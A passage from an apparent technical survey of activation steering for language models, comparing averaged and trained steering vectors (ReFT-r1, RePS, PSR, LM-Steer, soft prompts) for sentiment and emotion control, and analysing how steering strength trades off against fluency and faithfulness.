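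GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled by emotion, was an exception. Only 89 learned vectors were usable, and at layer 19 they reached 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the activations of the same 89 comments. With the full set of comments, the activations reached 0.90. Konen and colleagues couldn't rule out that the learned vectors' advantage was due to chance, which is a real possibility with 89 examples and six emotions.

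### The test on 99 prompts

A classifier's ability to read sentiment from a vector doesn't prove that adding the vector will change what the model writes. The researchers therefore gave Alpaca 50 factual prompts, such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?", and 49 subjective ones, such as "What do German bread rolls taste like?" They scored the answers for sentiment with VADER, a program that uses a dictionary of rated words and a few rules.

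On the subjective prompts, the averaged vectors steered more strongly than the learned ones, and steering toward positive sentiment worked better than steering toward negative. Answers to factual prompts hardly changed. That is reassuring, because a correct answer about the Mona Lisa should stay the same whatever sentiment the vector steers toward, but it also means that the method's success depends on which prompts the researchers choose.

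Steering could change the substance of the subjective answers as well as their tone. Asked for an anecdote about a vacation at λ = 1, the model described a happy family beach trip when steered toward positive sentiment, and a trip with racist abuse and a physical attack when steered toward negative. High strengths caused repetition, especially with the learned vectors. A learned vector for sadness made the model describe a character as "sadly sadly sadly". The paper's appendix shows a headphone review at increasing strengths, labeled as steering toward negative sentiment. The label is almost certainly wrong, because the outputs become more enthusiastic and end in "great great great".

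The evidence that averaging takes less computation than learning vectors is convincing, and the evidence that it steers more strongly is reasonably good. But part of its advantage comes from using far more data. When Konen and colleagues built averaged emotion vectors from only the 89 comments that also had learned vectors, neither kind was much use. The averaged vectors steered the subjective answers poorly and leaned toward joy. The learned vectors shifted most of the emotion scores, but at strengths of 0.75 and above the model mainly repeated emotional keywords.

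The learned vectors in this comparison were trained only to reproduce sentences, as in 2022. Training a vector directly on the wanted attribute is a different method, so the comparison doesn't show that gradient descent is a bad way to make a steering vector.

Konen and colleagues also tried prompting without a steering vector, adding "Write the answer in a positive manner" or the same sentence with "negative". On average, this had a minimal effect on sentiment. The prompt was a weak baseline because they tested many steering strengths but only one wording, with no examples of the desired tone, although they mention "very positive" as a way to ask for more. Alpaca's default answers could also be warm already, as with the unsteered headphone review, leaving little room for the prompt to make them more positive. The scoring may have favoured steering too, because positive words raise a VADER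 score, and even "great great great" would probably score highly.

The same sentence had a much stronger effect when it named an emotion, such as "angry". Alpaca could evidently follow an instruction about tone, so the sentiment result reflects this wording, model and scorer more than a general weakness of prompting. A later section covers subsequent studies that compared steering with stronger prompts.

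### Why restaurant reviews put food in the answers

Konen and colleagues noticed that steering with their Yelp vectors often seemed to add food to answers about other topics. They asked Alpaca what a day in a typical family looked like in 1980 and steered it toward positive sentiment at λ = 1.2. The answer praised the great food, then described a delicious breakfast, a home-made lunch and a varied dinner, and almost nothing else.

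This example is ambiguous because a family's day naturally includes meals. When the same group later put a similar question to a Llama 3 model without steering, the answer included bacon and toast for breakfast and spaghetti for dinner, though it also included school, work and television. The positive vacation story also mentions "all the delicious food". But the researchers don't report how often food appeared with and without steering, so the size of the effect is unknown.

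The leak is surprising because both halves of the Yelp data are about restaurants, so the subtraction should remove the subject. The halves may be unbalanced, like the soup and waiter samples in the previous section, with food mentioned more often in positive sentences and slow service in negative ones. Praise in restaurant reviews may also rely on food words such as "delicious", in which case balancing the halves wouldn't remove the leak. Konen and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

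Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested the effect of unbalanced topics directly. They built steering vectors for ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, using either a natural mix of topics or a skewed set with about 90% of its examples from one group of topics. Each vector was the concept's mean activation minus the average of all the concepts' means. With the skewed data, the vector pointed largely along the topic direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.849 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). Its AxBench score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306.

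When the researchers subtracted the topic component from the skewed vector, the score rose to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic caused the loss. But this correction requires topic labels, which most datasets lack. Their own method needs no topic labels. It keeps only the directions along which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of the other concepts. On the skewed data it scored 0.543, and its vector was almost unrelated to the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.071.

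Features other than topic can also end up in the averaged vector. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) examined datasets in which the model chooses between two answers. In some datasets, steering shifted the model away from the desired answer on nearly half of the examples. Part of the variation came from whether the desired answer appeared as "Yes" or "No", or as "A" or "B", but much of it remained unexplained.

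A vector from Yelp is therefore best understood as the difference between positive and negative Yelp sentences. It should work well on restaurant reviews but less well elsewhere, where it can add unwanted talk of food. A sentiment score won't reveal this problem, because the answer about the family's delicious meals is positive. Anyone who wants a general sentiment vector has to match the topics of the positive and negative sets, draw both sets from several domains, or check the outputs for off-topic content.

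### The human evaluation of 2026

Konen and colleagues had evaluated steering only with automatic scores. In January 2026 the same group published a study with human raters, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026). It tests steering toward emotions, using vectors averaged from activations on GoEmotions, so it doesn't directly check the Yelp result. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, a modified Llama 3 that had responded well to steering in early trials, and added the vectors at every layer, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35.

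After exclusions, 190 native English speakers took part. Each received one of 19 prompts and rated the model's answers for all six emotions and all eight strengths, scoring each answer from 0 to 7 on every emotion and on comprehensibility. The table shows the average rating of the emotion the researchers were steering toward, followed by three effect sizes. Each effect size is a partial eta squared, the share of variation in the ratings that a factor explains after leaving out the variation explained by the other factors.

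| Emotion | Rating at λ = 0 | Rating at λ = 0.35 | Effect of target emotion | Effect of strength | Effect of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.616 | 0.291 | 0.238 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.540 | 0.113 | 0.179 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.618 | 0.223 | 0.125 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.461 | 0.097 | 0.117 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.396 | 0.068 | 0.098 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

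People clearly noticed the steering for every emotion except surprise. The abstract's values for disgust, fear and surprise come from the "target emotion" column, which measures how much a rating depended on which emotion the researchers had chosen, averaged over all strengths. The "strength" column averages over all six targets, so its figure for disgust includes texts steered toward joy. The last column comes closest to measuring whether a higher λ raises disgust specifically when disgust is the target. Its values are smaller but still substantial for disgust and fear.

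Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, beyond which the text gets harder to understand. At that strength, disgust rose modestly from 0.75 to 1.98 and joy from 2.57 to 3.81. At 0.35, disgust was far stronger, but comprehensibility fell from 5.83 to 2.77. Steering strength had a larger effect on comprehensibility (0.488) than on any emotion.

The anger vector also added other feelings. At the highest strength, people rated the angry texts 3.10 for anger and 2.68 for disgust, and an automatic emotion classifier found more disgust than anger in them. Some of this overlap may occur because angry people often sound disgusted, but as with the food problem, the vector contains more than anger.

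The study shows that people can perceive the effect of averaged vectors. It had no prompting condition, so it could not test whether they would perceive the effect of a plain instruction just as well.

### Which text and which token to record

Averaging also requires choosing what the model reads and at which tokens to record its activations. Konen and colleagues had the model read finished sentences in the desired style. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (July 2026) tested whether this is a good choice. They made vectors for 20 targets, including happy, angry and emoji-heavy answers, mentions of a particular thing such as coffee, refusals, and nonsense. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

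For emoji-heavy answers, the source text was an instruction to use many emoji followed by a question, the same text plus an answer full of emoji, or the answer alone. The researchers recorded either the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens. An output counted as successful if a language model judged that it was readable and had the desired attribute.

| Text the model reads | Tokens recorded | Average success |
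|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | Last | 47.6% |
| Instruction and question | All, averaged | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | Last | 24.8% |
| Instruction, question and answer | All, averaged | 42.6% |
| Answer only | Last | 21.6% |
| Answer only | All, averaged | 19.8% |

The last row is closest to the recipe of Konen and colleagues, and it did worst. The best vectors came from text that contained no example of the desired answer. Ye and colleagues explain that at the last token of an instruction and question, the model is about to produce the behaviour, so its activation contains what it needs to start. After the answer, the activation mostly reflects the text already written.

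They tested the explanation on tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, which are finished as soon as the answer appears. Vectors recorded just before the answer steered far better than averages that included it. The distinction is less clear for style, because a cheerful tone has to continue through the whole text. An average over a cheerful answer therefore captures some of the preparation for the next cheerful word, which would explain why vectors from finished reviews steer the model at all.

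The researchers then improved the recipe by subtracting a better-matched text. In one example, the model reads an instruction to mention dogs, some sample answers, and an unfinished reply ending "I feel less stressed with my". It also reads the last question and the unfinished reply without the instruction and samples. The steering vector is the average difference between the two final activations:

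v = mean of (h_full − h_ending)

Both texts end in the same words, so the subtraction removes what those words contribute and leaves mainly the preparation to mention a dog. On Gemma, this raised success to 86.3%, compared with 60.1% when subtracting ordinary negative examples and 28.8% with no subtraction. The three methods ranked in the same order on the other two models.

These percentages are the best that each recipe reached over a range of layers and strengths, so a user who fixes the settings in advance should expect lower ones. The ranking seems sound, because recording the last token of the instruction and question still beat averaging over the answer by 20 to 29 percentage points when the researchers chose the settings on one set of questions and tested on another. But they built each vector from only 16 texts, whereas Konen and colleagues could average over half a million sentences,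 and nobody has yet run the comparison on Yelp at that scale.

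## Training one vector for an attribute

Gradient descent can also train a vector for an attribute, instead of for a single sentence as in the 2022 work. The training loss rewards the attribute directly, and the result is one small vector that works on any prompt.

### A soft prompt trained with a classifier

PPLM calculated a new classifier gradient for every token. Ajwani, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Plug and Play with Prompts*, used a classifier's gradient to train a soft prompt that they could keep. Their prompt for GPT-2 Large has 30 vectors of 1,280 numbers, or 38,400 numbers in total. GPT-2 reads these vectors before an unfinished sentence and then continues the sentence. Training repeats four steps:

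1. GPT-2 Large continues an opening with the trained vectors in front of it.
2. A smaller GPT-2, already trained as a sentiment classifier, reads the result. Its classification error is the sentiment loss.
3. GPT-2 Large continues the same opening without the vectors. The fluency loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets of token probabilities, which grows as they move apart.
4. The gradient of (sentiment loss + 0.15 × fluency loss) passes back through the frozen models and updates only the 30 vectors.

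Training replaces each chosen word with a sharpened weighted average of word vectors, as in the cross-aligned autoencoder of 2017, so both models need the same vocabulary.

For Yelp, the researchers trained the classifier on 18,000 positive and 18,000 negative examples from Shen and colleagues' data. They trained the prompt on only 480 openings, which GPT-4 wrote. After one pass through the openings, GPT-2 continued "Our last visit to this restaurant turned out" with "to be a disaster." After six passes, it continued with "to be a great experience."

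The table gives control accuracy, as measured by a separate classifier, on Yelp and on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-5). GPT-2 Large both generated the text and calculated its perplexity.

| Method | SST-5 accuracy | SST-5 perplexity | Yelp accuracy | Yelp perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 29.2% | 12.5 | 39.6% | 11.7 |
| GPT-2 Large, best of three | 54.2% | 32.8 | 70.3% | 35.4 |
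| Instruction in words | 42.7% | 12.7 | 54.2% | 11.9 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 52.1% | 31.6 | 70.8% | 32.7 |
| PPLM | 58.3% | 39.9 | 56.7% | 49.2 |
| GeDi | 70.3% | 127.3 | 60.4% | 82.4 |
| Soft prompt, no fluency loss | 35.4% | 60.3 | 41.7% | 81.7 |
| Soft prompt | 61.5% | 25.0 | 57.3% | 20.6 |
| Soft prompt, best of three | 92.7% | 24.6 | 91.7% | 20.4 |

The fluency loss is clearly necessary. Without it, the Yelp prompt produced repetitive text that the scoring classifier rated hardly better than unsteered text.

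The paper's main claim, that the soft prompt far outperforms the other methods, depends on the last row. With one sample per opening, the soft prompt beat a plain instruction on Yelp by only three percentage points, or about two of the 64 test openings, and did worse than five examples in the prompt. Ajwani and colleagues write that they chose the best of three samples by perplexity and diversity, but neither criterion should raise sentiment accuracy by 34 points. If each sample has a 57.3% chance of the right sentiment, the chance that at least one of three has it is 1 − 0.427³, or 92.2%, which is almost exactly the reported figure. The same calculation for SST-5 gives 94.3%. The selection therefore probably favoured samples with the right sentiment. The single-sample rows are the fairer test, and they show the soft prompt to be a moderately good method with unusually fluent output.

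### LM-Steer: changing the output word vectors

Han, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, left the input and the layers alone and changed the prediction head. The logit of a word v is c · e_v, where c is the final activation and e_v is the word's output vector. LM-Steer replaces each output vector with

e′_v = e_v + εWe_v

Here W is a trained square matrix and ε is the steering strength. The new logit is

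c · e′_v = c · e_v + ε c · (We_v) = (c + εWᵀc) · e_v

The last expression shows that changing every word's output vector steers the model because it has the same effect as adding the vector Wᵀc to the final activation. Wᵀc depends on the context, whereas a constant vector added in the same place can only give each word a fixed bonus, as in the first section's toy model.

Suppose the output vector e_v is (1, 0) for "hot" and (−1, 0) for "cold", and the final activation c is (0, 1) after "The soup was" and (0, −1) after "The beer was". All the logits are 0, so each word has a 50% chance in both sentences. If W has a 1 in the second row of its first column and zeros elsewhere, the added term is the second number of c times the first number of e_v. At ε = 1, after "The soup was", the logit for "hot" rises by 1 and the logit for "cold" falls by 1, which makes "hot" 88% likely. After "The beer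 was", the signs reverse and "cold" becomes 88% likely. Both changes make the review more positive, and a constant bonus for each word could not produce both.

Han and colleagues also prove that a change of style is equivalent to a linear change in the word vectors. For the proof, they treat language as a hidden Markov model, an older type of model that moves at random between hidden states, and leave out the softmax function. The result is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't guarantee that the method works on GPT-2.

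The training loss uses positive and negative texts together:

loss = −Σ log P₊(x) over positive texts − Σ log P₋(x) over negative texts

P₊ is the model with ε = 0.001 and P₋ is the model with ε = −0.001, so the same matrix W is trained to fit praise when ε is positive and complaints when it is negative. To generate text, the researchers set ε to 0.005 or −0.005, five times the training strength. For GPT-2 Large, W has 1,280 × 1,280 numbers, about 1.6 million, or 0.2% of the model's size. They also trained a second matrix of the same size to capture the general difference between the training texts and ordinary web text, which doubles the number of trained parameters.

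For sentiment, they trained on SST-5 and used the DExperts test, which has neutral, negative and positive prompts. Every percentage in the table is the share of continuations that were positive, so lower is better when steering toward negative sentiment.

| Method | To positive, neutral prompts | To positive, negative prompts | Perplexity | To negative, neutral prompts | To negative, positive prompts | Perplexity |
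|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.3 | 50.0% | 99.1% | 29.3 |
| Constant bonus per word | 86.4% | 25.6% | 99.5 | 14.3% | 73.7% | 51.0 |
| DExperts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.8 | 3.8% | 36.0% | 45.9 |
| LM-Steer | 90.7% | 41.2% | 41.2 | 8.0% | 54.8% | 57.7 |

LM-Steer controlled sentiment better than the constant bonus in all four tests, as the algebra suggests. It was better than DExperts at turning negative openings positive, but clearly worse at steering toward negative sentiment. Its text was also less varied. The paper's LoRA baseline, when trained toward positive sentiment, continued neutral prompts positively only 26.9% of the time, well below the unsteered model. Something probably went wrong in that run, so the result is weak evidence about LoRA.

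LM-Steer adds about 24% to the running time, whereas DExperts nearly doubles it. A trained matrix W can also be transferred to another model. The researchers fit a matrix H that maps the new model's word vectors onto those of GPT-2 Large, using about 4,000 shared words, and then use HᵀWH as the new model's steering matrix. In their toxicity tests, the transferred matrix kept part of its effect. They acknowledge that LM-Steer mainly controls wording, which suits sentiment better than attributes that depend on sentence structure or argument.

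### ReFT-r1: one vector that detects and steers

ReFT-r1 again steers the middle layers, this time in instruction-tuned models. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method along with a benchmark, also called AXBENCH, that covers hundreds of concepts such as "terms related to online gambling". For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that include it, and the model to be steered wrote 72 ordinary answers. The researchers trained vectors for two layers of each model, Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

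The simplest approach is to train a vector w that makes the example answers more likely when added to every activation. In Wu and colleagues' tests, this plain vector steered worst of twelve methods. ReFT-r1 was the best of the steering vectors, though still behind prompting. It requires the same vector to recognise the concept as well. The vector w has length 1, and each token gets a detection score:

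aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ · w)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. During training, the method averages the k highest scores in the text and uses the result, m, as the steering strength at every token:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + m · w

loss = −Σ log p(correct token | earlier tokens, steering) + c · Σ aᵢ over tokens outside the top k

Suppose the concept is praise, k is 1, and the four words of "The soup was wonderful" have scores of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 4. The method adds 4w to every activation, and the penalty is c × (0 + 0.5 + 0.5) = c. Gradient descent can reduce the penalty by changing w so that "soup" and "was" score lower, and it can reduce the first term by making 4w more useful for predicting the sentence. To do both, w must point in a direction specific to praise.

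After training, the user ignores the detection scores and adds a chosen multiple of w at every token, as in the basic steering equation. The user can also use the same vector to detect the concept in existing text, where it did about as well as DiffMean.

### RePS: learning from pairs of answers

The plain vector's last place seems to have had more to do with how it was trained than with the idea of using one. A few months later, much the same team (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*) kept the ordinary language-modelling loss but multiplied the vector by a randomly chosen strength during training, from 2 to 20 on the Gemma 2 models. Vectors trained this way outscored ReFT-r1 on the same benchmark. The trained vectors usually had a length of only 20 to 30. Multiplying them by the strength brought their effect closer to the size of the model's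 activations and made the results vary much less between training settings.

Their main proposal was a new loss, reference-free preference steering (RePS). Each training example consists of an instruction x, an ordinary answer y and an answer yᶜ that includes the concept. In one example, the instruction is to explain what a fixed asset is. The ordinary answer defines the term, and the answer for a biochemistry concept compares a fixed asset to a protein. The preferred answer is just the one that fits the current steering direction, since no person ranked the answers.

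The objective has two halves:

Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|yᶜ|) · log p(yᶜ | x, steered) − (1/|y|) · log p(y | x, steered)

Δ⁻ = (β⁻/|y|) · log p(y | x, removed) − (1/|yᶜ|) · log p(yᶜ | x, removed)

loss = −average of [ log σ(Δ⁺) + log σ(Δ⁻) ]

Its terms have the following meanings:

- *Steered* means that the model adds f · w, plus a single trained bias number, to the activations at one layer. The strength f is the randomly chosen multiplier. Under steering, the answer with the concept should win.
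- *Removed* means that the model subtracts whatever part of each activation points along w: h − ReLU(h · w)/‖w‖² · w. If w = (1, 0), this turns (2, 1) into (0, 1) and leaves (−2, 1) alone. With the concept removed, the ordinary answer should win.
- |y| and |yᶜ| are the answers' lengths in tokens. Dividing by them stops a long answer from losing simply because it contains more tokens.
- β⁺ = max(log p(y | x) − log p(yᶜ | x), 1), calculated without steering. It gives more weight to the answer with the concept when the original model finds that answer unlikely. β⁻ swaps the two answers and is usually 1.
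- σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ rise.

Suppose the unsteered model gives the ordinary answer a log probability of −20 and the answer with the concept −50. Then β⁺ is 30. If the steered model's average log probability per token is −1.5 for the answer with the concept and −2 for the ordinary one, Δ⁺ = 30 × (−1.5) + 2 = −43. Raising the average for the answer with the concept by 0.1 increases Δ⁺ by 3, while lowering the average for the ordinary answer by 0.1 increases it by only 0.1. With a large β⁺, this half of the objective works mostly like the standard language-modelling loss, with a weak penalty on the ordinary answer. This may help explain why Wu and colleagues found that RePS and training with the standard loss produce vectors with similar directions.

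RePS is "reference-free" because it doesn't reward the steered model for staying close to the original. BiPO, a preference method from 2024, compares the two models' probabilities in its loss. Wu and colleagues argue that this comparison limits the vector's effect when the original model would almost never show the desired behaviour. BiPO did far worse than RePS in their tests.

One of their examples steers toward a sentiment concept, "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". They asked the model which herbs can be dried and set the strength to 40, twice the highest value used in training. The RePS vector produced broken phrases about "vibrant and warm moments of pure joy", while the vector from ordinary training produced little but fragments and repeated words such as "delightful". Neither answer named a herb. The RePS output is slightly more coherent, but the automatic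 judge's fluency scores followed similar trends for the two methods.

### Imitating a prompt, token by token

All the vectors so far come from examples of text. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, instead trained a steering method to copy what a successful prompt does inside the model. They first let the model answer a prompt that includes an instruction, such as one to flatter the user. They then run the model on that same answer twice, once with the instruction in the prompt and once without it. The effect of the instruction on token i at a given layer is

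Δᵢ = hᵢ(with instruction) − hᵢ(without instruction)

Adding Δᵢ back at each token reproduces the effect of the instruction at that layer. A prompt therefore acts like a steering vector that can change at every token. A constant vector could have the same effect only if Δᵢ kept the same direction and length throughout the answer.

The length varied greatly across tokens. In Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction to flatter the user had its strongest effects at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn toward or away from flattery, and almost no effect at many other tokens. This is partly because answer tokens can get information from the instruction only through attention, whose weights differ from token to token.

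The difference matters for sentiment too. The word after "The soup was" may decide whether the review is positive, while the word after "The soup was served in a" will probably be "bowl" either way. A constant vector strong enough to change "bland" to "tasty" is applied at the same strength before "bowl", where it can only make the text worse.

The new method, prompt steering replacement (PSR), calculates a separate strength for each token from the token's own activation:

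hᵢ′ = hᵢ + λ · ReLU(hᵢ · w + b) · z

The vector z gives the direction, w and b determine how strongly to steer at each token, and λ is the overall strength. The first section's toy model had the activation (−0.5, 2) after "The soup was". With w = (0, 1), b = −1, z = (1, 0) and λ = 1, the token's strength is ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, and the activation becomes (0.5, 2). This change raised the probability of "good" from 27% to 73% in the first section. If the activation after "served in a" is (0.5, 0.5), the strength is ReLU(0.5 − 1) = 0, and PSR leaves the activation unchanged.

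Heyman and Vandeputte tested two main losses. One is the mean squared difference between the activations under PSR and those under the real prompt, at the steered layer and all later ones. The other is the negative log probability of the prompted answer, which doesn't compare activations. In most experiments, they added a small penalty to stop the token strengths from all falling to zero. For personality traits, they generated up to 1,000 prompted answers per trait and trained PSR only on those that were coherent and showed the trait.

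The method can steer one layer or all of them. With a single layer, token-specific strengths clearly improved control of personality traits. When the researchers steered every layer, constant strengths did nearly as well. This may be because, in their measurements, a constant vector at one layer left the activations further from the prompted ones than they were without steering, but later layers partly corrected this. Wu and colleagues had tried learning a strength for each token and found negligible gains, so the benefit seems to depend on the layers steered and the training method.

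PSR also works poorly for some instructions. On formatting tasks, such as dividing an answer into sections, the activation loss barely improved for several instruction types, probably because a single direction can't represent them. Sentiment is a simpler attribute and may suit the method better, but the researchers didn't test it separately.

Other work from 2026 uses simpler rules to avoid steering every token. Prefix Steering, from *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), applies a constant strength for a fixed number of tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trains vectors that act only on the prompt. CLABS, from *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), keeps the strength fixed but adjusts the probability of steering at each token to stay within a budget.

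The table compares the five trained methods. The first two rows give parameter counts for GPT-2 Large, and the rest give them for Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers.

| Method | Trained parameters | Data for one attribute | Where it acts | Reusability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | 38,400 | 480 openings, plus a classifier trained on 36,000 labelled Yelp examples | Before the input | Any opening; one prompt per sentiment |
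| LM-Steer | 1.6 million, doubled during training | Positive and negative texts | Output word vectors | Both directions; partly transferable to other models |
| ReFT-r1 | 2,304 | 72 answers with the concept and 72 without | One layer, every token | Any prompt; also detects the concept |
| RePS vector | 2,305 | 72 instructions, each with two answers | One layer, every token | Any prompt; can also suppress the concept |
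| PSR | 4,609 per layer | 72 pairs of prompts with answers, or up to 1,000 answers per trait | One layer or all, with a separate strength per token | Any prompt; adjustable overall strength |

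## Steering strength, fluency and transfer to new tasks

The user must choose the steering strength λ for every kind of steering vector. High strengths produced repetitive text from GPT-2 in the 2022 experiments and from Alpaca in 2024. Later work explains the repetition and measures how high λ can be set for different attributes and tasks without degrading the output.

### Why more strength stops helping

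Suppose three words can follow "The soup was": "bland", "good" and "wonderful", with logits of 2, 1 and −2. For each unit of λ, a positive vector lowers the logit of "bland" by 1, raises "good" by 1 and raises "wonderful" by 2.

| λ | P("bland") | P("good") | P("wonderful") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 1 | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| 3 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 0% | 12% | 88% |

As λ increases, the probability of "good" rises at first, then falls because "wonderful" gets a larger bonus. At λ = 8, "wonderful" has 99% of the probability. If it gets the same bonus at every later token, the model will keep repeating it.

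*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that in a simplified model steered with DiffMean, most tokens' probabilities rise, peak and then fall as λ grows, while those of the tokens with the highest log-odds scores keep rising. A token's log-odds score is its average log probability after texts with the attribute minus its average after texts without it. The total probability of the attribute's tokens follows an S-shaped curve. The proof assumes that each attribute has its own separate set of words, which isn't true of real language, but the researchers found mostly the same curves in eleven real models. When they steered toward joy at λ = 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

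They also calculate the cost. For small λ, the model's average loss on its training text rises by

increase in loss ≈ ½ · (average variance of the log-odds scores) · λ²

The loss of fluency grows with the square of the steering strength λ, so halving λ cuts the loss to a quarter. This is why weak steering can seem to have almost no effect on fluency.

At the other extreme, when λ is very large, the prompt no longer affects the output. Transformers rescale the final activation to a standard size before calculating the logits. In the first section's toy model, the activation was (−0.5, 2) and the steering vector was (1, 0). Rescaled to length 1, the activation is (−0.24, 0.97) without steering, (0.98, 0.21) at λ = 10 and (1.00, 0.02) at λ = 100. The second number, which carried information about the text so far, is almost zero at λ = 100. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output of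 a real transformer also depends only on the steering vector when λ is very large.

Text usually breaks down long before that. The common explanation is that the later layers learned to process the activations that ordinary text produces, and a strong vector moves the activation outside that range. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn this idea into two curves. Preference is the model's leaning toward, say, a positive restaurant review over a negative one. Utility is its ability to write a readable review at all, and "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##" would have high preference but low utility. On a log-odds scale, they model the two as

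preference = (a · λ + b) · D(λ) + c

utility = u · D(λ) + d

D(λ) measures how well the later layers can still process the activation. It is close to 1 when the activation is near its usual range and falls toward 0 far from it. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Preference therefore rises almost linearly while D is close to 1, then levels off or collapses, whereas utility only declines.

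The curves closely fit measurements from Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, with R² above 0.95 in most cases. This only modestly supports the explanation, because D has three adjustable constants on each side of zero, and a formula this flexible could fit many smooth curves. Fine-tuning and LoRA gave similar curves when the researchers scaled up the change in weights, so the trade-off isn't unique to steering vectors.

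But leaving the usual range can't be the whole problem. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a random steering vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce exactly. This is true even of weak steering, which usually leaves the text fine, so how far the activations are from the usual range must matter. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) suggests that later layers pull slightly disturbed activations back toward natural ones, and that steering works when it pushes an activation into a different natural region. This would fit the abrupt flip of the dessert sentence in 2022.

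Xu and colleagues also tested a remedy, a training loss called SPLIT. It trains the vector on answers with and without the attribute, so that both remain easy for the model to write, and adds a penalty whenever the preferred answer doesn't lead by a set margin:

loss = w₊ · L₊ + w₋ · L₋ + γ · max(0, margin − (L₋ − L₊))

L₊ and L₋ are the losses on the two answers, and the weights w₊, w₋ and γ set the balance. On ten AxBench concepts, SPLIT vectors scored higher overall than RePS vectors on Gemma (1.65 against 1.56 out of 2) and almost the same on Qwen (1.65 against 1.64).

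### Sentiment in summaries

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) measured how steering strength affects a practical task, summarizing chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They used 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion weights. For sentiment, toxicity and readability, they built DiffMean vectors from 100 pairs of short texts that differed mainly in the attribute being steered.

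With the smallest Llama model, the sentiment of news summaries rose with the steering strength λ. On a scale from −1 to 1, it averaged −0.55 at λ = −2, −0.30 at −1, −0.08 without steering, 0.20 at 1 and 0.79 at 2. Prompting the model to stress the negative or positive side gave averages of −0.30 and 0.27, so steering with a strength of 1 in either direction had about the same effect as prompting. At λ = 2, the spread between summaries shrank from 0.5 to 0.1, which suggests that the model wrote very positive summaries of both good and bad news.

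The researchers give the clearest figures on quality for the readability vector. A language model rated 250 summaries at each strength from 0 to 1:

| λ toward simpler text | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

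Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 makes the text as simple as it will get, and raising it above 1 only makes the text worse. Braun and colleagues report that quality falls substantially beyond a strength of 2, but by that point this vector had already reduced fluency by more than half. Steering sentiment did less damage. On Llama 8B, the summaries' similarity to human-written references held steady at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. Larger models generally tolerated stronger steering.

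Before the text became repetitive, the model began to invent facts that suited the requested tone. One article reported criticism of the airline Finnair for claiming that it didn't fly over Ukraine. At λ = 1.5, the smallest Llama model wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". In 25 of this model's summaries, people counted 4 contradictions of the source without steering, 9 with positive steering and 10 with negative steering. With readability steering, they counted 5 and 7. For Llama 8B, sentiment steering raised the count from 1 to 4 (positive) and 3 (negative). These samples are small, but it makes sense that sentiment steering led to more contradictions than readability steering, because making bad news cheerful requires omitting or inventing something, while simplifying it doesn't.

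Steering for toxicity had little effect below λ = 2, probably because of the models' safety training, and at that strength the quality of the text was already deteriorating. The toxicity vector also made summaries more negative, but the sentiment vector didn't make them more toxic.

Combining a vector with an instruction in the prompt worked best. On Gemma 12B, the combination at a strength of 0.5 moved sentiment about as much as the vector alone at 1.5. This is useful because text quality usually holds at 0.5. The advantage shrank at higher strengths, where the combination also reduced quality more than the vector alone did.

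Braun and colleagues also tried switching the vector off for any token whose activation already lay further toward the attribute than the average positive example. On Gemma 4B, this reduced the damage to the text but also weakened control over the attribute. In news summaries, for example, it lowered the sentiment effect by 0.12.

### The cost to other abilities

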